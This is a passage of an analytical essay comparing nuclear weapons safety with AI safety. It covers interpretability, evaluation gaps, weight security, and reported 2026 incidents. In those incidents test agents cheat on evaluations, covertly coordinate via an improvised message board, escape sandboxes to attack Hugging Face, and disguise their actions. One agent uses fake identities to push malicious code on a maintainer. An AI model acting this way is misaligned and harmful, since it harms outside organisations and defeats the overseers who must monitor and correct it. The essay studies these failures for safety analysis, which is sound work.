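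Trident II, then a new submarine missile, carried eight warheads in a ring around its third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate. If someone mishandled the missile while loading it, pieces of the motor might hit the side of a warhead in several places at once. One-point safety covers a detonation that starts at a single point, so it doesn't establish whether a warhead would be safe after several impacts. The Navy could have used an insensitive explosive, which takes an impact at about 1,200 miles an hour to detonate, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. But that would have meant less range or yield, or one fewer warhead, and in 1983 officials judged the safety benefit to be minor. The panel asked for an immediate review, without claiming that the officials were wrong, because by 1990 people better understood how uncertain that judgement had been.

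Kidder was less worried. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report to Congress from the same period, he called the weapons' nuclear safety record "perfect". That was true, but the three-dimensional calculations had revealed a danger that no accident had exposed. Later in the decade, the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group with no reason to flatter the weapons laboratories, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, partly because the military had retired older weapons.

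The failures were not well understood when the weapons entered service, and the experts changed their minds more than once. But they always knew which sequence of events they had to prevent, and the physics didn't change between studies, so better computers helped them answer the same question more accurately. Once engineers found a problem, they could trace it to a specific component, such as a switch or an explosive, and replace that component.

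Even then they could not prove that they had met the 1968 limits. The panel called it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a risk was as low as one in a million. Weaver is more confident in a properly built ENDS weapon, but his confidence depends on multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, which requires the parts to fail independently. He concedes that this is harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex. One in a million is best seen as a target supported by a good engineering argument and, in some cases, a good deal of testing.

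### Why nobody can do the same for a model

An AI developer can read every weight in a model and knows exactly what arithmetic turns an input into an output. Nobody has such complete information about a burning warhead. But the developer can't work out from the weights which inputs will make the model fail or what it will do when it fails. The only reliable way to find out what a large model does with an input is to run it.

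AI models also have no counterpart to the five steps at the start of this section. A model might give dangerous medical advice, write code with a security hole, or delete a user's files. All of these come from the same network that produces its useful answers, and no one has found a part that every harmful output needs but useful ones don't. Developers can block steps outside the model, for instance by denying it access to the files. This works much like the barriers in a warhead, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful.

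*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists this opacity as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, and names the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference. Opacity seems to be a difference too, because nuclear engineers knew which failures to look for, even though they were often wrong about how a weapon would behave in a fire.

### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model. One of the more impressive recent results is from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into words.

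A language model processes its input in layers. For each piece of text it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates until the final list can be converted into a prediction of what comes next. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at a middle layer would change the final list, both at that point in the text and at later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over a thousand text samples to capture how a pattern of numbers affects the model's output generally, rather than in one particular text. Applying the average to a new list from the same layer gives a ranking of the words that the model is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them.

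Some of the results bear directly on safety. When one model read code that contained a bug, or search results with hidden instructions meant to hijack it, the lens showed that the model had registered the problem internally. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick", which the model had not written.

This is an advance on judging a model only by what it writes, but it is still far from what Sandia can do with a warhead. The researchers believe that the lens captures the relevant structure only approximately and incompletely. It picks out only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, although the authors are working on extensions. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. More importantly, the lens cannot read most of what a model represents. When the researchers suppressed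 the part it can read, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to a brain, which makes a deliberate plan available for its owner to describe but not the circuits that control breathing. The comparison also shows the limits of the method. The word "trick" is a good reason to investigate if it appears, but without it the model may still do something harmful by a route the lens can't detect. A warhead's barrier is useful because it covers every way in, and nobody can yet say that about any tool for reading a model. The malicious model is also an easy case, since the researchers knew it had been trained to misbehave and what to look for.

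### What tests can measure

If developers can't predict a model's failures from its internal workings, they have to test its behaviour, and even basic measurements can be hard to make. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses several measures, including the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

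METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the model often cheated. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what the evaluators did about this:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
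| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if the attempt had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It fell back on other test scores and the general trend in AI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

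METR's estimates measure ability, whereas Walske's figures are failure rates. But METR's evaluators faced a difficulty that Sandia's engineers didn't have in the same form. After the engineers put a strong link in a furnace, they could see whether it had opened. METR's evaluators could see what the model did, but they still had to decide whether it counted as doing the task. Depending on the rule they used, the largest estimate was about 24 times the smallest, and they couldn't have found out which rule was right by doing more runs.

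The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches similar conclusions about the whole field. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its description of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report also warns that even developers often find new capabilities and behaviour hard to predict. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) adds that many safeguards are improving and some kinds of error have become less common, but that risk management remains "fallible", partly because some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

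This difference between warheads and models affects the hopeful argument indirectly. Like the later safety features, a good understanding of failures came too late to explain most of the clean record, but it gave people a reason to expect the record to continue and a way to find the weapons that might end it. AI developers would lack that reason even if their systems had a clean record. The difference does not affect the pessimistic argument, which never depended on anyone understanding the weapons well.

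### Twelve failures a week

Suppose an AI company's chatbot met Walske's strictest number and failed in only one exchange out of a billion. If it had 1.2 billion weekly users who each had ten exchanges with it a week, it would fail 12 times a week on average, or more than 600 times a year. The same failure rate applied to 24,000 warheads would probably produce no failures.

The comparison is unfair because a warhead failure is a nuclear explosion, while most chatbot failures are things like a wrong date or a bad recipe. Twelve of those a week would be far fewer than today's models make. An exchange also differs from a weapon's lifetime, since Walske's number covers years of storage and handling, whereas an exchange may last a few seconds and usually gives the model no opportunity to do serious harm.

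"One in a billion" isn't a safety standard until someone specifies what is being counted, and Walske was trying to end confusion on this point. If the company wanted no more than one disastrous failure in a century, and every exchange carried the same risk, it would need a failure rate of about one in 60 trillion exchanges. Ordinary testing can't establish a rate that low, so engineers would have to show that most exchanges couldn't lead to disaster, and then concentrate on the few that could.

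The average of 12 also doesn't show how the failures would be distributed. Every user may be talking to a copy of the same model, so if an unusual phrase makes one copy fail, it will probably make the others fail too. The service might therefore go for months without a serious failure and then have a hundred thousand in a day because someone posted the phrase online. Warheads of the same type also share flaws, but only a crash or a fire exposes them, and no single crash involves the whole stockpile.

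Shared flaws also make it difficult to reproduce the protection that two strong links provide. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand attempts, and a second model checks its work. If their errors are independent and the checker also fails once in a thousand times, a dangerous mistake gets through only once in a million attempts. But if the checker is a copy with many of the same blind spots, it might miss half of the first model's mistakes. Then one gets through every 2,000 attempts, which is 500 times as often. A checker from a different company might do better, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

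### The advantage of cheap experiments

The best reply is that an AI model is far easier to experiment on than a warhead. The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them. Engineers can burn or crush parts, but this destroys them, and they can afford only so many. Researchers can run a model on the same input thousands of times, restoring it exactly after each attempt, and can alter one thing inside it to see what changes. For its evaluation, METR used a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the finished one, and could read the unedited reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

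Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that directly. They found that concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active inside the model, and removing these concepts eliminated most of the improvement. This is close to how an engineer would like to work, because they made a change, measured its effect, and tested whether the supposed cause was the real one.

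Corrections can also reach AI models much sooner than they reached nuclear weapons. A government review in 1985 found it "distressing" that the military had waited until 1984 to start modifying weapons, when the technical means had been available since 1973. An AI company can replace the model behind its service for every user in a day. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would require three billion exchanges without a failure, but the imaginary chatbot would have that many exchanges in less than two days.

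Those exchanges would be evidence only if someone could recognise a failure when it happened, and billions of recipes and homework questions reveal little about how a model behaves with access to a power company's network. If the public does the testing, the first serious failure would also happen in actual use. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, but they can't include inputs that nobody has thought of.

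Knowledge of AI failures may not build up as knowledge of weapon failures did at Sandia. A metal's melting point is the same in every weapon that uses it, so what engineers learned from burning one switch helped them design the next. Retraining an AI model to fix one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere, so the company needs to test it again. Some methods do carry over between models, and the Jacobian lens already works on other developers' open models. But each new model has a new set of weights, so a researcher who has found the cause of a failure in one model still has to check whether the next one fails for the same reason.

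## Inert weapons and AI systems that adapt

A fire in a crashed bomber burns the same way whatever safety devices the warhead contains. If engineers fit a better strong link, the fire doesn't get hotter or move to an unprotected spot. The warhead is also inert and doesn't respond to its own safeguards. A barrier that can withstand a certain fire today will withstand the same fire tomorrow if its condition hasn't changed. Parts do age, though, and Sandia's engineers misjudged for years how some of them behaved in heat.

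When a safeguard blocks one route to completing a task, an AI agent may try another, and what it learned from the first attempt may help with the second. It can do this without malice or any plan for the future. Agents are useful in large part because they keep trying things until something works.

Suppose there are twenty ways past a barrier and engineers close nineteen of them. If an accident hits one of the twenty at random, they have cut the risk by 95%. An agent with enough time to try all twenty will find the one they missed, so they have only delayed it. (Real agents don't try everything, and the last route may be too hard for them, so closing the others is still worth doing.)

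This difference is critical for the hopeful argument. Some mixture of engineering and luck kept the bombs from exploding in accidents, but the hazards weren't searching for ways around the safeguards. At Goldsboro, for example, the last switch held in a crash where nothing was trying to close it.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, Gibbons's main example, is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report in August, on the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

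The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

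The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. In May, some agents that needed files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software. By May 26, agents had used the same service to reach the internet. A month later, others gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

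The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it had found, and set up a fresh copy with no messages. Testing resumed on July 7. By the evening of July 8, agents had built new message boards by a different method and were reaching the internet through a weakness nobody had known about.

About 1,200 agents used the main board over the next few days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20.

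The two reports differ about what the agents were after. OpenAI says that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Its analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so the two accounts mostly overlap. (METR did not have time to check those labels carefully.)

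Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the answers they were supposed to obtain by hacking. But they had read the paper describing the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained any other way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to get around a safeguard that didn't exist. A weapon's safety switch, by contrast, makes no difference in a fire unless somebody has installed it. Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks that the task turned out to be "not impossible after all", but METR found no general method of fooling the scorer by July 13, when the period it studied ended.

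The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. The totals that AISI gives for each model work out like this:

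| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

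Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Accounts of such incidents often blur this distinction. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Daalder describes this as three breakouts from a sealed environment, whereas Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes it to misconfigured tests. An agent that uses access left open by mistake has shown less ability than one that defeats security controls, although the difference may not matter to the organisations attacked.

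### Barriers that fail one at a time

The one-in-a-million figure for two independent strong links assumes that a single accident must defeat both. An agent can often get past barriers one at a time. If each attempt on a barrier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the agent keeps its progress after passing the first, it needs an average of 2,000 attempts to pass both, whereas it would take an average of a million accidents for one to defeat both links.

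Those numbers are invented, but the agents at Hugging Face did advance in this way. They began with login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and each success gave them access that helped with the next. In under 13 hours, they went from running a program on one machine to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping and independent controls, so that agents would have to get around all of them simultaneously. That is good advice, but agents can defeat the controls one at a time unless someone notices the first breach and closes it before they get through the second, and in July OpenAI took 11 days to notice a breach.

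The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. If 1,200 isolated agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, and on average about one does. If the agents can communicate, the first to find a way out can tell the rest, so there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will know it. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack. The Los Alamos scientists who worried about POPCORN faced a physical version of this problem, in which one bomb sets off others, but that can happen only if the bombs are close together.

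Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help other agents. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found the instructions and reused the accounts. The ten runs in which AISI found unsanctioned actions therefore can't be treated as independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

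The investigation had a similar weakness. METR's investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was too much for people to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators noticed no outright lies but say they might have missed them.

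### Hazards that weren't on the list

Engineers can list the abnormal environments that a warhead might meet. Their list was incomplete for a long time, as the fire on the icy taxiway in Indiana showed. But that combination of cold and heat did not result from anyone's choice of safety switch, and they could study it by freezing and burning parts.

OpenAI also had a list of worries, which were that agents would make unauthorised connections, reach prohibited sites, or do things on the network that nobody could trace. These were sensible worries, and the first two came true, but the company did not anticipate that agents would use a software store to send each other messages. Even in early July, after responders had seen the first message board, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know that it existed or understand why it mattered.

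The store was partly a safety measure, since it let agents get software without contacting public sites directly, but it became their main route to the internet. Sagan found the same pattern at Thule, where a bomber that was there to prevent a false alarm could have caused one. That would have required the bomber to crash in a particular place, whereas agents with blocked tasks were looking for anything that might help, and the store was one of the few things they could reach.

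AISI's case added the hazard that an agent might try to persuade people. AISI had not seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way before. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had considered that risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Even if the simulated network and the challenge had stayed the same, the list of hazards would have grown because the models had changed.

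Some protection is still possible. Warhead designers managed without a complete list by blocking a step that every explosion needs. Both of July's incidents required an internet connection, so cutting it off completely would have prevented them. But the testers allowed some access because OpenAI's agents needed software to do their tasks, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do with the resources of a real attacker. An agent that can reach nothing is safe but of little use, roughly like a bomb without its nuclear capsule.

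### When the test affects the behaviour

A switch melts at the same temperature in a laboratory furnace as in a burning aircraft, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. One run can't show how fast it rises in others, but it suggests developers can't assume it will stay rare.

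A model may behave well in a test and worse afterwards, but a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may do things to it that it would otherwise avoid. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they treated the situation as fiction, and calls the evidence so far mixed. Either way, AISI set out to measure hacking ability, but its results depend partly on how the model interpreted the test.

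A test may be a poor guide even when a model doesn't recognize it as a test. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had longer to work. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had solved. A short test with solvable tasks might therefore have revealed very little.

Training can also change how a model responds to the next barrier, whereas Sandia could burn switches repeatedly without making the next fire more dangerous. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the accidental internet access were available. In some training tasks, agents got around a restriction and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely later. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that agents probed their surroundings outside the permitted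 limits more often as training went on.

OpenAI later created a new test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, so the July tests probably overstated the risk in ordinary use. But this is the company's own result, from a test designed after the incident. And if customers ran a hundred times as many agents on comparable tasks, that would cancel out a hundredfold reduction.

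### What the sceptics get right

All of this happened in tests for which OpenAI and AISI had switched off filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Many of the tasks in ExploitGym were probably impossible, and AISI had set up some of its runs wrongly, which led the agent to conclude mistakenly that it had to go beyond the task's limits to succeed. Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. It also reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power.

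Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, stresses that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Fortune (2026), his main impression was that it was exploring what it could do, and rather cautiously. METR's findings are broadly compatible with his. The agents often tried to deceive automated checks, but usually only the one blocking their next step, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. Neither OpenAI nor METR presents evidence that the agents had aims beyond doing their own tasks and helping other agents with theirs.

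The suspicion that this was a stunt is the weakest of these points. AI companies do benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and OpenAI admits in its report that its staff traced an alert in June to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue. The points about test conditions are much stronger. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers.

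They are less convincing as a reason to think that the incidents don't matter for safety. The 1968 limits for warheads were set on the assumption that crashes and fires would happen. For an AI agent, a broken task and a disabled filter are abnormal environments, and they aren't especially rare. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a solution of the intended kind, and until this summer disabling filters was common practice in tests of this type.

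The test conditions don't explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined the attack. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server". Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, so the others could have done the same.

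The lack of long-term aims is reassuring about a different danger, that an agent will try to escape human control for good. Such an agent would presumably hide from people and wait for a better opportunity. Some agents did deceive people in July. AISI's agent disguised what it had done, and agents attacking Hugging Face gave malicious code harmless-sounding descriptions. In both cases, the deception seems to have served the task at hand. METR had not agreed to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. But agents defeated several real barriers while trying only to get a passing score.

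The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That is enough to show that the July incident wasn't a one-off, but it isn't a failure rate, because the count combines very different kinds of misbehaviour and there is no total number of runs to compare it with. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. Calling it a major warning shot seems fair, but the incident reports don't settle whether it will be the last.

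### The agent as a disloyal insider

Fires and crashes belong to the safety side of surety. On the security side, designers always assumed a thinking opponent who would look for another way in if one was blocked. The two-person rule exists because someone certified to work on a weapon might be disloyal, and PALs exist because someone might get past the guards.

An adaptive agent is more like a disloyal insider than a faulty fuse. It starts inside the organisation, with access the organisation gave it. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with credentials the company had issued to them, without exploiting any weakness. The accident record is therefore the part of nuclear history least applicable to AI. The security record applies somewhat better, because it comes from measures designed to stop people who would look for a way around them.

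But the security record is hard to interpret without knowing how many insiders seriously tried to defeat the controls. For accidents, the Pentagon's list at least gives a count of the times something went badly wrong. If hardly any soldiers ever tried to set off a weapon without authority, the absence of unauthorised explosions is better evidence that soldiers were reliable than that the locks worked. The habit of asking what a trusted person could do with their access carries over best to AI safety.

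The comparison with a human insider also fails in some ways, perhaps most importantly in the number of copies an AI system can have. Large human conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If each person who hears of a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plot involving 20 people has only about a 12% chance of staying secret, and one involving 700 has almost no chance. METR searched all of its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, none of which told anyone. Some wrote that they had no way to report anything, but they didn't look for one.

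This weakens any version of the two-person rule in which the second "person" is another copy of the same model. Such a rule might still prevent some harmful actions. When one agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher from a hacked account, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the objector was probably taking part in the rest of the hacking, so it wasn't the kind of check the Pentagon intends the second person to be.

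Agents also work much faster than the people watching them. The two-person rule depends on the second person seeing a colleague reach for the wrong switch in time to intervene. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked in parallel, day and night. AISI's staff responded quickly by human standards once they received the alert, but the agent had already been active for days.

The military can examine a person's life before trusting them with a weapon, and it keeps checking for signs of trouble afterwards. An AI model has a training record instead of a life history, and in principle that record is more complete than any file on a soldier. But OpenAI discovered only after the attack that agents had learned to set up improvised channels during training. An interview with the model would be an evaluation, and a model that recognizes it is being evaluated may behave differently. The threat of punishment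 may not help much either. A soldier who tampers with a warhead can expect prison, but some of the agents on the message board sought out others that were near the end of their runs and talked them into risky experiments by arguing that they had little left to lose.

In other respects, an AI insider is much easier to deal with than a human one. OpenAI could shut the research model down, lock away its weights, and hand over transcripts of what its agents had written while they planned the attack. In them, the agents openly discussed how to fake the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that they intended to alter the record of their reasoning. Investigators have no comparable record of a human suspect's thinking. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning in its logs throughout the attack, but such evidence can help stop an attack only if someone reads it while the agents are still working.

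## Countable weapons and copyable models

OpenAI could lock away its research model because, as far as anyone knows, it had every copy. People guarding a warhead don't have to worry about copies elsewhere, because a warhead is in only one place at a time and making another takes plutonium or enriched uranium, a specialised factory and considerable time.

### What counting makes possible

Each warhead is a separate object, so the military can give it a serial number, record its location, and check that record in person. It can also recall weapons to repair a fault and know when it has repaired them all. The 1990 panel could say what share of the stockpile had ENDS only because someone could count the weapons with and without it. Dismantling a warhead also removes it for certain, because nobody can restore it from a backup.

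Counting also limits the uncertainty when something goes missing. The location of Iran's roughly 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has been unclear since the American and Israeli air strikes. According to RFE/RL's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, it may be under rubble in a mountain bunker, or the authorities may have moved some of it. But inspectors know roughly how much they are looking for, so if they find 400 kilograms, they will know that about 50 are missing. Matthew Sharp, a former National Security Council official, explains that if inspectors can measure the uranium before Iran dilutes it, they can use simple arithmetic to work out what to expect afterwards. They can then measure the diluted product and seal it.

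### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

An inventory is reliable only if the people responsible for it check it carefully. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 carried twelve cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, the Air Force was gathering these missiles at Barksdale to eliminate them eventually under arms treaties. All twelve should have had inert warheads, but six had nuclear ones.

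Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, but a study led by Larry Welch, a retired general, found that they had not followed the procedures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the bomber's crew had the last chance to notice, but they inspected the missiles under only one wing, which held the inert ones. The aircraft landed at about 11:30 a.m. and sat on the ramp for nine hours before a Barksdale crew came to unload it. The crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. Kristensen writes in *The Minot Investigations* that the Air Force had lost track of the warheads for a total of 36 hours.

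The four checks at Minot were clearly far from independent. People are more likely to skip a check when they assume others have done theirs, so a fifth group might not have helped much. Michael Wynne, the Air Force Secretary, blamed a breakdown in handling procedures, and DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* lists three commanders who lost their posts. The Defense Science Board (2007) looked for deeper causes and made 16 recommendations.

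Minot doesn't fit the pessimistic argument very well. The Cold War was long over, and the Air Force was retiring these missiles rather than rushing to field more. Kristensen describes the nuclear mission at the time as declining. Neglect seems a more likely cause than competition.

Six warheads had left the bunker at Minot, and the crew found six on the aircraft at Barksdale, so they knew no others were missing. Engineers could also have opened the warheads to check whether anyone had tampered with them in the meantime.

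### A theft that leaves nothing missing

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a later inventory would not reveal the theft. The company has to detect the act of copying, for instance by monitoring its network traffic. Copying can also be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

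The Pentagon's demand that a stolen weapon be recovered immediately has no real equivalent for weights. Police might seize the thief's drive, but they couldn't show that it was the only copy. The thief could also train the stolen model further, perhaps to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and any fix that the company later made to its own version wouldn't reach the stolen one. (Running a frontier model still takes expensive hardware, so a thief with no access to a data centre couldn't do much with it.)

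This difference is critical to the hopeful argument, at least on the security side. At Minot, the military's procedures failed for a day and a half, but the Air Force still got all its warheads back and no one else obtained any of them. If a company lost control of its model weights for that long, it might never learn how many people had copies.

In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, gives the number of distinct ways to attack the weights as 38. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the scale roughly as follows:

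| Level | What the protection should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders |
| 5 | A state that has made the company a priority target |

The speaker can only estimate which security levels companies have reached, because that information isn't public. Level 5 remains a goal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, partly because AI will help weaker attackers too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first version of the requirements.

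That standard describes level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. This is vaguer than Walske's one-in-a-million limit, but a number would be hard to defend because the chance of a theft depends on how badly a state wants the weights and which of the 38 routes it finds open. Engineers can't measure those factors with a physical test, such as heating a part in a furnace.

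Guarding the weights isn't enough either, because a rival might prefer to learn how to make its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how. Unlike weights, it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Nuclear weapons had a similar problem. The Manhattan Project's scientists already understood that the bomb had no essential "secret" whose protection would stop others from building one, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists. But a government that knew how to build a bomb still had to get the plutonium or enriched uranium.

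### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy them without stealing them. Gibbons quotes two writers who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a capability to the public. They are right about the weapons themselves. Governments have shared nuclear technology and argued over who should have it, but none has ever made warheads available to the public.

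A company that runs a model on its own servers can still recall it. When the US government imposed its export control in June 2026, Anthropic could cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because customers had access to the models but no copies of them. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) calls the result a global pause. A hosted model is easier to recall than a weapon because nothing has to be physically returned. With an open-weight model, the government would have had to find every computer that held a copy, including those in countries where it has no authority.

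Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If that holds, even perfect security at the leading companies would keep a given level of ability out of general circulation for only about four months. After that, anyone with an internet connection and enough chips could run a model with that ability. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and ended when another superpower, the Soviet Union, built its own bomb.

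An average like this can hide differences between skills. Open models may be close behind on common tests but much further behind on the particular skill that someone is worried about. Publishing a model's weights also benefits safety, because outsiders can't study the model properly without them. But a developer that discovers a danger a month after publication can't take the model back.

### No useful time in storage

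A warhead's main job is to deter an enemy, which it does while sitting in a bunker, and it has to be ready but never has to go off. AI Frontiers argues that having even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has monumental implications for a state, whereas an AI system's value depends on how well it performs compared with others. At Epoch's rate, a company that locked its best model away for a year would release it well behind models anyone could download for free.

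A company also recovers the cost of a model only by running it. It wants as many people as possible to use the model, for as many tasks as possible, and increasingly with access to their files and accounts. Wider use and access make the company more money, but they also give the model more chances to do harm. The owner of a warhead can handle it less and lose hardly any of the benefit.

The nuclear safety record is probably due in large part to weapons being idle. Most were in storage most of the time, and accidents became rare once the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. AI models are in regular use, so this difference also removes a cause of the clean record and seriously weakens the hopeful argument. It doesn't weaken the pessimistic argument, and perhaps strengthens it a little, because AI companies generally need to deploy their models to pay for them.

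Companies sometimes hold a model back from the public, but they usually go on using and testing it themselves, so it isn't quite in storage. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

### Is computing power like plutonium?

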